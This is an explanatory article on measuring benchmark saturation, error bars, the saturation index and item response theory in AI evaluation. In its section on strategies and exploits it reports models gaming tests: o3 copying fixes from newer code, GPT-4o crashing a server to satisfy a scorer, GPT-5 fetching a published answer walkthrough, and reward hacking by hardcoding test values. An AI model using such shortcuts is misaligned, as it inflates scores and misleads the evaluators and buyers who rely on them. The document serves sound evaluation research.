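# How to detect benchmark saturation and reliance on one exploitable strategy in AI evaluation

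## What a benchmark score can and cannot tell

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The result is usually a single percentage. Developers publish these percentages in release announcements, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge what the newest systems can do.

A benchmark's percentage score commonly stops being informative in two ways. The best systems may all score about the same, near the top of the scale, so the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. High scores may also come from a shortcut that earns credit without the work the designers wanted to test. Both can happen on the same benchmark, and the percentage alone doesn't reveal either.

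### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark consists of items, which are questions or tasks that are scored separately. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 items. Each is based on a real bug report from an open-source Python project, and the system under test has to change the project's code to fix the bug.

The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether a system solved an item. On SWE-bench Verified, it is a program that runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. Other benchmarks compare a short answer with a stored one, or have a second language model grade an essay against a list of criteria.

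A language model by itself only produces text. To work on a code project, it needs a harness, the software that surrounds it during a test and supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. The harness turns the model's text into commands, runs them and returns the results, often over many rounds. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model can score differently in a different harness. The transcript is the full record of one run, with the instructions, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results. Scorers mostly check the end state instead, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

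The last step is to average the results across items. In the simplest case, each item counts as 1 or 0 and the score is the mean, so solving 400 of 500 items gives 80%. But a system's results vary from run to run, so evaluators who allow several attempts must choose how to count them. If a system solves an item 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, its expected score on that item over three attempts is 75% when evaluators average the attempts, about 98% when they require at least one success, and about 42% when they require three.

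### How much of a score is chance

Even a clean average is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its designers could have written. Another draw would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For items marked simply right or wrong it is

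√(s(1−s)/n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, which here runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

The standard error shrinks slowly as benchmarks grow. At the same 80%, it is 3.1 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, and about 0.6 on MATH, a mathematics test with 5,000. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when he accounted for the grouping, compared with 0.44 when he did not. Small leads therefore may not reflect a real difference. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, reports that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often small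 enough to be due to chance.

The standard error reflects luck in the choice of items and in the system's answers, but not whether the successes were genuine. Suppose a system answered 400 of 500 items correctly but copied 30 of those answers. Its score is still 80%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Increasing the benchmark to 50,000 items would reduce the standard error to 0.2 points but would not reduce the share of copied answers.

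### Saturation and stagnation

Discriminative power is a benchmark's ability to separate systems by more than measurement noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the loss of this ability among the best systems when their scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the benchmark allows. If the leaders' scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit, the benchmark has stagnated. On a 500-item test, five leaders between 94% and 95% would normally mean saturation, and five leaders between 31% and 33% would mean stagnation. The difference matters because a stagnated benchmark can recover without new items if a new kind of model scores well above the rest.

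The highest allowed score, the ceiling, is often below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of 500 items, an honest and fully capable system can reach only 96%. Few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of their ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score anyone has achieved instead. This is a weakness in an otherwise sensible scheme, because it puts the leading system at the ceiling by definition. Their saturation index, which grades how tightly the top five scores cluster relative to noise, rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, but some of these could be stagnated in the stricter sense. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses an even looser definition in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). The guide counts a benchmark as saturated when performance on it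 no longer usefully differentiates high-scoring models, and it doesn't mention a ceiling.

Reaching human level is different from saturation and stagnation. Suppose human experts average 85% on a test of 2,000 items and three systems score 86%, 91% and 96%. All three have passed the experts, but their scores are still far enough apart to rank them. On another test, the experts might reach 95% while every leading system stays around 60%, which is stagnation far below human level. Human baselines are also a poor reference point in practice, because many benchmarks have none and the others measure them inconsistently.

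Saturation is not always a problem. If a benchmark's items are sound and cover the skill being tested, many systems may score near the maximum because they have mastered that skill. Showing that the items meet these conditions requires evidence about how the systems got their scores.

### Strategies, exploits, contamination and reward hacking

A strategy is a way of reaching an answer, defined so that two reviewers reading the same transcripts would sort the runs the same way. One strategy on SWE-bench Verified is to find the faulty code and repair it. Another is to download a newer version of the project, where the bug is already fixed, and copy the fix. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its old transcripts and found that OpenAI's o3 model had succeeded this second way twice.

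An exploit is a strategy that earns credit without doing what the item's designers meant to test. CVE-Bench, for example, gives an agent a server with a known security flaw. On one item, the agent has to use the flaw to send the server into an endless loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the run earned credit.

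*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines evaluation cheating by the gap between what a task is intended to measure and how its designers implemented it. NIST's *Background* to the same work states that the evaluator's intent, not the model's, determines what counts as cheating. This makes the judgement tractable, because evaluators don't have to establish whether the model "knew" it was cheating, but it also requires designers to write down what they intended. Unexpected solutions can be legitimate. Anthropic describes an airline-booking task in which its Claude Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the scorer marked the attempt as a failure.

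Contamination is a system's exposure to test items or their answers, during training or during the test. Public test questions may end up in a model's training text, and the model may later recall the answers. During the test, an agent with internet access may look them up. CAISI found OpenAI's GPT-5 doing this on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles taken from past competitions. The model fetched a published walkthrough, searched the page for the secret string and submitted it. A model can look up answers even if the benchmark appeared after its training ended. Copying from an answer file is an exploit, but Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a reachable file does not invalidate a run if the agent never uses it.

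In reward hacking, a system finds and uses an exploit to collect reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high reward. For example, a model training on programming tasks may learn to write the exact values the tests check straight into its code. The code passes the tests, so training makes the model do this more often. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces such behaviour to two overlapping causes: a reward rule that credits the wrong thing, and an environment with gaps that let the agent get round the challenge.

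Researchers define "reward hacking" differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, apply the term to any agent that maximizes a score without performing the intended task, whether or not this happens during training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) also includes data contamination. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a separate term, "specification gaming", for models in deployment. Published rates of "reward hacking" may therefore count different behaviours, so the definitions need checking before the rates are compared. A score can also be misleading without any reward hacking, because a faulty scorer can give full marks to an empty submission.

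### Concentration, exploitability and detectability

Once a reviewer suspects that a score rests on a shortcut, there are three different things to measure.

Concentration is the degree to which successful runs rely on one or a few strategies. If 90 of 100 successes came from copying a published fix, the score depends heavily on that strategy, and blocking it could remove most of the score. The tools for measuring concentration come from economics and ecology, where they describe how much a few firms dominate a market or a few species dominate a habitat. Concentration would also be at its maximum if all 100 successes came from honest repairs, so a high value does not prove wrongdoing.

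Exploitability can describe a scorer or a player. A scorer's exploitability is the credit a system can get without doing the task. If a blank submission passes 30 of 100 items, exploitability is at least 30%, even if no real system has ever submitted a blank. Computer security testers similarly attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do, and Wang and colleagues have automated such attacks on benchmarks. The game theory meaning, which matters for benchmarks where systems compete against each other, is a player's loss to the best counter-strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, while someone who picks each move at random with equal probability loses nothing on average to any opponent.

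An exploit's detectability is the probability that a given detector flags a run that used it, at a stated false-alarm rate. The measure comes from diagnostic testing in medicine. The false-alarm rate is essential because a detector that flags every run catches every exploit but is useless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs used an exploit, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest runs. It flags 40 of the runs that used the exploit and 19 honest runs, and misses the other 10 that used the exploit.

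Counts of discovered exploits are hard to interpret without this last measure. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a review of all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard that set eight scores to zero and changed no system's rank. Even after this unusually thorough review, the paper warns that seeing no exploits does not establish their absence. CAISI had people confirm each successful case of cheating it reported, but allows that its search tool may have missed others. Hamin and Edelman therefore present their rates as lower bounds. These range from 0.1% of logs for code lookup on SWE-bench Verified to 4.8% for crashed servers on CVE-Bench.

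The three measures can vary independently. A scorer may be easy to exploit even though no system has exploited it yet. A rare exploit may be undetectable with any available detector, while a common one is obvious to anyone who reads a transcript.

No agreed standard appears to combine concentration, exploitability and detectability. Research on each developed separately, and official guidance on testing AI is new. CAISI put draft guidelines out for comment in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guide of July 2026 lists loopholes among the common problems of evaluation, but does not cover how to interpret results. Shao and colleagues found no common procedure for attributing shortcuts and quantifying their effect across benchmarks, and proposed one of their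 own. For now an evaluator has to report all three properties side by side, each with its own method.

### Four benchmarks with the same score

The leading systems could score 95% on each of four 500-item benchmarks for quite different reasons. The standard error would be about 1 point in every case, so neither the scores nor their error bars would distinguish the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Why the leaders score 95% | Check that separates this case |
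|---|---|---|
| A | They have mastered the task | Give them new items of the same kind and difficulty, and attack the scorer: the score holds and the attacks earn nothing |
| B | The answers leaked | Replace the items with equally hard ones that no system can have seen: the score falls |
| C | The scorer is weak | Submit work that does not do the task: it earns credit |
| D | The items are too easy for the skill they claim to cover | Add harder items that test the same skill: the systems spread out |

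A and D are the easiest pair to confuse because the systems really solve the items in both. They differ in the claim attached to the score. A score of 95% on two-digit addition is good evidence that a system has mastered two-digit addition, but very poor evidence of mathematical ability. Studying scores on the existing items will not settle which claim is justified. The cases can also overlap. For example, a benchmark may have leaked answers for some items and a scorer that accepts blank files for the rest. Mastery is the hardest of the four to establish because the evidence for it is mostly failed attempts to show one of the others.

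## Testing whether the leading systems can still be told apart

If the leading systems' scores differ by more than chance would produce, the benchmark still separates them and is neither saturated nor stagnated. If they don't, the evaluator has to find out whether the systems really are equal or the benchmark is too small to show the difference. The statistics are elementary, but many reports comparing systems ignore uncertainty, as NIST notes in a list of open problems in AI measurement.

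### Choosing the systems to compare

An evaluator should decide which systems count as "leading" before looking at the gaps between their scores. Akhtar and colleagues use the top five, because most of the leaderboards they studied listed five to seven recent, capable models. With only three, one odd score can change the result. A longer list includes older models, whose lower scores make the benchmark seem better at separating the leading systems than it is. Five variants of one model would make it seem worse, because their scores would be close together on any benchmark.

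The scores also have to be comparable. Akhtar and colleagues found benchmarks with several leaderboards that used different set-ups, and many leaderboards that nobody had updated. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders. It allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to find each model's best performance. None of the error bars below account for differences in set-up. If one developer gave its system ten attempts at each item and another gave its system one, the gap between their scores is poor evidence of a difference between the models.

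### Comparing item by item

Suppose the first system on a 500-item benchmark solves 405 items (81%) and the fifth solves 395 (79%). With only the published percentages, the standard error of the difference comes from combining the two systems' own standard errors:

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₅²)

The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the 2-point lead runs from about −3 to +7. This calculation assumes the systems answered different items. They answered the same ones, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by using the difference between the systems' scores on each item.

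For items marked right or wrong, only the disagreements matter. Suppose both systems solve 380 items and both fail 80. On the other 40 they disagree, with the first system alone solving 25 and the fifth alone solving 15. If b and c are those two counts, the paired standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives √(40 − 100/500)/500, or about 1.3 points. The interval narrows to between −0.5 and +4.5. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would need about 2,000 items to get the same precision.

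The interval still includes zero, so these two systems remain indistinguishable. A rougher check gives the same answer. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 40 tosses split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. If the systems had instead disagreed on only 12 items, split 11 to 1, the scores would still be 81% and 79%, but equally good systems would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from the published percentages, which is a strong reason for developers to release item-level results.

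When they don't, a correlation helps. Miller shows that the paired standard error equals

√(SE₁² + SE₅² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₅)

where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' item scores. A correlation of 0.5 would give 1.8 points in the example above, and the 40 disagreements correspond to a correlation of about 0.75. Miller asks developers to publish these correlations along with the differences and their standard errors.

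His example shows how much this can change a conclusion. It compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH. Counting wins would favor Dreadnought, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. HumanEval is small and MGSM repeats the same problems in translation, so the confidence intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

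*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting protocol for software engineering tests, points out that pairing applies to results on the same problem. One system's third complete run does not correspond to another system's third run unless the experimenters linked them by design. The protocol asks for the difference, its interval, the name of the test, the p-value, the chosen significance level and a measure of effect size.

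The 1.96 rule behind these intervals also assumes a reasonably large benchmark. A position paper cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using the rule with fewer than a few hundred data points. On a benchmark with a few dozen items, the coin-toss calculation is safer because it is exact at any size.

### Repeated runs and related items

Running each system K times on every item reduces the error caused by randomness in its answers. Miller's method averages each system's K results on an item, then applies the paired calculation to those averages. Averaging divides the variance from this randomness by K. It doesn't reduce the variance that comes from which items the benchmark happens to contain, so the benefit of more runs levels off. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, two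 runs cut the variance of one system's score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Extra runs help most when the benchmark is small and a system's answers vary a lot between runs. For a benchmark of 198 items, Miller calculates that going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. He warns against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to make answers more consistent. Lowering it changes the system being tested, and in one of his examples it triples the part of the variance that repeated runs can't remove.

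Treating ten runs of 500 items as 5,000 independent results is a common mistake, because answers to the same question are related. *evalci* avoids it by resampling related results as a group, such as all the answers to one question. The same method works for several questions about one passage. On MGSM, which has 2,500 questions but only 250 distinct problems, Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

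Errors like these seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40–60% too small. The true standard errors would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, and many published "significant" leads would become ties.

The right width for error bars also depends on the claim. The most detailed official treatment of this is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains how the report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. With enough runs, an evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy almost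 perfectly. Generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the questions are only a sample, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer choosing a system for new work needs generalized accuracy, and so does anyone asking whether a benchmark still ranks systems by skill.

### Comparing all five at once

Comparing every pair among five systems takes ten tests. At the usual 5% level, each test of two equally good systems has a 1-in-20 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. In 19% of 2,000 simulations, at least one of the six pairs looked significantly different.

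The gap between first and fifth is especially misleading because it is by definition the largest of the ten pairwise gaps among the top five systems. If all five are equal and their errors are independent, this gap will exceed 1.96 times its standard error about 29% of the time. Tukey's range test accounts for choosing the largest gap by raising the threshold to about 2.73 standard errors.

Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether any of the models differ, such as a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which separates variation due to the models from variation due to the questions. If the result is significant, evaluators then test individual pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of pairs, so at a level of 0.05, ten comparisons would each need a p-value below 0.005. Holm's less strict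 version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10 and the next with 0.05/9, continuing until a p-value misses its threshold. Evaluators have to count every comparison they could have reported, so *evalci* corrects across all pairs by default.

The correction changed the conclusions when Mandujano Reyes applied it to real data. He compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects. Their scores were close, from 23.8% to 29.1%, but the overall test found clear differences. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and only three did after it. One of those three would have narrowly missed significance under another defensible analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Pairing cut the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, a smaller effect than in the invented example. The leaders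 on a saturated benchmark probably agree on far more items than these weak, older models do.

### When no difference appears

Failing to find a difference does not show that the systems are equal. In the 500-item example, the paired interval of −0.5 to +4.5 is consistent with both a tie and a 4-point lead. To claim equality, an evaluator must set a margin in advance, say 1 point, and show that the whole interval falls inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes this approach and fixes its equivalence bounds before the comparison.

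Power analysis shows beforehand what a benchmark could detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference of δ at the 5% level, Miller's formula gives the number of items as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. For right-or-wrong items, V is the share of items on which the systems disagree minus the square of the gap, so 40 disagreements in 500 give 0.08 − 0.02², or about 0.08. Detecting a 2-point lead would then take about 1,560 items. With 500, the smallest reliably detectable lead is 3.5 points, and with HumanEval's 164 it would be about 6. Miller's own illustration needs 969 items to detect 3 points, from which he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

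A benchmark can therefore have too few items to separate the leading systems even when it is first released, and a purely statistical definition of saturation would count it as saturated. Adding more items of the same kind would fix this. If the leading systems have no room left to improve, the benchmark needs harder items instead.

Official guidance covers parts of this procedure. The International Network's guide tells evaluators of the newest models to pay special attention to saturation when choosing benchmarks, and says power analysis can show whether a benchmark has enough items. CAISI's draft guidelines include a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's report recommends that evaluators state their statistical model openly. It favours generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests on 22 AI models and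 three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than the usual averages, but they require more assumptions. None of these documents appears to set a threshold for calling a benchmark saturated.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index to work across dozens of public leaderboards, where item-level results are rarely available. It therefore uses only the number of items, n, and the scores of the first- and k-th-ranked systems, s₁ and sₖ, with k normally set to 5.

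The calculation begins by shrinking the number of items to an "effective" size, n^α. The default α is 0.5, which takes the square root, so 500 items count as about 22. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the paper's concern was that the largest would have tiny standard errors and almost never count as saturated. The standard error of the gap is then

SE = √( (s₁(1−s₁) + sₖ(1−sₖ)) / n^α )

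The next step divides the gap by this error to give R = (s₁ − sₖ)/SE. The index itself is

S = exp(−R²)

It equals 1 when the first and fifth scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues divide the results into five bands, which correspond to the following values of R.

| Band | Saturation index S | Gap in standard errors R |
|---|---|---|
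| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

In the example with scores of 81% and 79%, using all 500 items (α = 1) gives a standard error of 2.5 points. R is then about 0.79 and S about 0.54, which is moderate saturation. With the same scores and benchmark, the default α = 0.5 raises the standard error to 12 points, so R falls to about 0.17 and S rises to about 0.97, which is very high saturation.

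### Does the index measure what it claims?

A case with a known answer can test the unadjusted index. Suppose five systems are exactly equal and their errors are independent. Chance alone will spread out their scores, and at α = 1 the expected value of R is about 1.64. That corresponds to an S of about 0.07, which is in the low band. About 81% of such benchmarks would be rated low or very low, meaning that the equal systems are well separated, and only about 2% would be rated high or very high.

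Real systems tend to fail the same items, which brings their scores closer together. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected R for five equal systems drops to about 0.82 and S rises to about 0.51. Even then, the index would miss most cases in which all the systems are equal.

Setting α to 0.5 corrects this, but the size of the correction depends on the number of items in the benchmark and has no statistical basis. With independent errors, the expected R for five equal systems corresponds to an S of about 0.68 on 50 items, 0.89 on 500 and 0.97 on 10,000. The adjustment also hides real differences. If the first system scores 83% on 500 items and the fifth scores 76%, the gap is 2.75 ordinary standard errors, which exceeds even Tukey's stricter threshold. The index is still 0.71, which counts as high saturation.

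Recalculating the paper's five case studies at α = 1 shows how much the results depend on the choice of α. The case studies are MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH; LiveBench, which has regularly updated questions; LiveCodeBench, which tests programming; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of difficult academic questions.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S at α = 0.5 | R at α = 1 | S at α = 1 |
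|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.60 | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 1.40 | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 2.88 | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.15 | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | 8.70 | under 0.001 (very low) |

All five change band, but their order stays the same. The full study has the same pattern. When α changes from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same band, but the rank correlation is 0.92. Comparing the top three systems instead of the top five leaves 48.3% in the same band, again with a rank correlation of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the signal is stable, because the order holds and most moves are to a neighbouring band. That supports using the index to rank benchmarks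 by saturation, but not to count how many are saturated, since that number depends heavily on α.

The bands also conflict with the paper's own significance test, which treats the leaders as statistically similar when R is 1.96 or less. That corresponds to any S above about 0.02, so the leaders count as statistically similar across most of the "low saturation" band. Humanity's Last Exam falls in that range, with an R of 1.23 at the default setting, yet the paper says it has strong discriminative power. That description fits the ordinary standard error, which puts the leaders nearly nine standard errors apart, but not the index's inflated one.

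The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the formula does not account for how much room is left above the top score. Two leaders at 95% and 94% on 500 items get an S of about 0.98, and so do two leaders at 33% and 31%. LiveBench has the highest value in the table although its leaders scored only around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to four kinds of task and found the same ambiguity. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Nearly all the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing has a lower ceiling because its quality depends partly on the reader's taste, which no model can know from the prompt. If so, the writing benchmarks are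 saturated. They could instead have stagnated, and the index gives the same value in both cases. Distinguishing the two requires a separate estimate of the ceiling, and the first step is to find the broken items.

The index is still useful for screening many leaderboards when only the scores are available. For a decision about one benchmark, the paired difference with its corrected interval, reported with the distance from the top score to the estimated ceiling, is better evidence.

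### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers, keeping those that appeared in at least five. They added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The 29 they rated as highly or very highly saturated had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Because the index is sensitive to α, the finding that nearly half are saturated is best read as specific to the default setting. For example, LiveCodeBench is among the 29, although its first and fifth systems differ by 2.88 ordinary standard errors. The leaderboards also date from the time of models such as GPT-5, so the ratings of individual benchmarks will have changed.

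Older benchmarks were saturated more often. The share that were saturated was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those over 60 months, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. It is consistent with developers gradually tuning their systems to a fixed benchmark, but the study cannot show that this is the cause. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger, which may explain some of the difference. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks did not differ meaningfully in saturation.

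The study's conference slides list private test sets under "myth busting" and report that keeping questions private does not protect against saturation. But the study compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a split that uneven would have arisen by chance about 6% of the time. A sample this small could hardly have detected a protective effect, so the question is still open. Private questions are also meant to stop systems from learning the answers, and a benchmark can do that well and still saturate because the systems have improved.

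The finding that larger benchmarks saturate less has a different weakness, because the formula for the saturation index already includes the number of items. If the first system scores 82% and the fifth 78%, the index is 0.89 on 500 items and 0.64 on 8,000. Larger benchmarks would therefore tend to have a lower index even if size had no effect on the gap between the leading systems. The same problem affects the study's regression, in which age and size were the most consistent predictors.

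If the leading systems were truly equal, the gaps between their scores would shrink on larger benchmarks faster than the index allows for, and larger benchmarks would be rated as more saturated. They were rated as less saturated, which suggests that many of the gaps were not just sampling noise. Some may reflect real differences in skill, and others may come from leaderboards that tested their systems under different conditions. Plotting the raw gaps against benchmark size, with every system run in the same harness, would help separate these two causes.

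## Finding which questions still separate systems and which are broken

When the leading systems tie on a benchmark, many of its items may not help rank them because the systems all pass or all fail those items. The items they all fail may be very hard, or the scorer may be rejecting correct answers. Readers can't distinguish these cases from published percentages or the saturation index built on them. Doing so requires a response matrix, a table showing which systems passed which items.

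### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It gives each test taker, here an AI system, an ability θ, and gives each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, predicts the chance of success from the difference θ − b alone. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

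P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a system's ability equals the item's difficulty, P is 0.5. If ability is one unit above difficulty, P is 0.73 when a = 1 and 0.95 when a = 3. If it is one unit below, P is 0.27 when a = 1 and 0.05 when a = 3. The item with a = 3 therefore much more clearly separates two systems on either side of its difficulty. If a is close to zero, strong and weak systems have nearly the same chance of passing. If a is negative, weak systems do better than strong ones, which usually means something is wrong with the item.

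Software estimates all these values together by searching for the ones that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of abilities to 1.

Estimating an item's difficulty requires knowing both the share of systems that fail it and how capable those systems are, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains. Suppose ten systems take a test. The five strongest pass item A and the five weakest pass item B. Both items have a failure rate of 50%, but A is working normally and B probably has the wrong answer in its key.

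A rougher check needs no special software. For each item, an evaluator calculates the correlation, across models, between passing it and the score on the rest of the benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) used this older approach, called classical test theory, to compare MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro items separated models better, both overall and at most levels of difficulty, but the paper used different samples of models for the two tests, which may explain part of the gap.

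### How much information an item carries

Item information measures how much a system's result on an item narrows down its ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the information summed across items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this formula to choose which question to give a model next.

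An item's information, a²P(1 − P), is largest when P is 0.5 and shrinks as success or failure becomes certain. An item that a system passes half the time has information of 0.25a², while one it passes 98% of the time has about 0.02a². If all items have equal a, a 500-item benchmark on which the leaders pass each item 98% of the time provides about as much information about them as 39 items they pass half the time.

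The loss is easy to miss because the score's error bar shrinks near 100%. On 500 items, the standard error is 0.6 points at a score of 98%, compared with 2.2 points at 50%. But real improvements also change the score less. If a = 1 and a system's ability rises by half a unit, its score goes from 50% to about 62% on the well-matched items, but only from 98% to 98.8% on the easy ones. That gain is more than five standard errors on the well-matched items and little more than one on the easy ones.

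High discrimination helps only near an item's difficulty. If a system's ability is four units above the difficulty of two items, the item with discrimination a = 2 gives less than a tenth of the information of the item with a = 1, because the system is almost certain to pass the more discriminating item. Evaluators should therefore calculate information at the ability of the systems they want to compare, since an item that ranked last year's models very well may be useless for ranking this year's.

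In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build an adaptive test. They fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested training snapshots of six other models, always choosing the item that was most informative at the snapshot's estimated ability. To check the results, they used each snapshot's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same skill. With 10 items per benchmark, the prediction was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ordinary accuracy on 10 random items. With 500 items, the average errors were closer, at 8.3 and 9.1 places.

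The adaptive test also delayed saturation. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, one model's accuracy stayed flat through the last 30% of its training while its estimated ability kept rising, so some of the apparent saturation came from averaging over items that no longer provided much information. This evidence comes from models still in training, most of them small. The method also can't make a benchmark harder. Items that none of the 102 models solved all received the same maximum difficulty, so the test could not use them to rank a much stronger system.

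### Finding broken items from the pattern of results

The same data can point to faulty items. Benchmarks commonly report an average score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this average captures everything the results reveal about a system's ability, the Rasch model must hold. Under that model, systems that pass one item are never less likely to pass another, so no two items should be negatively correlated. An item that correlates poorly with the rest may therefore be faulty.

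They applied this test to nine benchmarks with results from 40 to 91 models each, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items on each one. On the benchmark where the test worked best, 84% of those items had real flaws. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, an earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and the expert found 16 more. Some of the faults were in the scoring program. One question gave prices in dollars and cents, but the scorer accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

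Such faults can change the ranking as well as the scores. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the revision and the second-highest after it. A model can lose many points because of how it formats its answers, and this can't be seen from the average score.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look directly for items that strong systems can't pass. Their four-parameter model adds a floor c, mainly for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong system matches the answer key:

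P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

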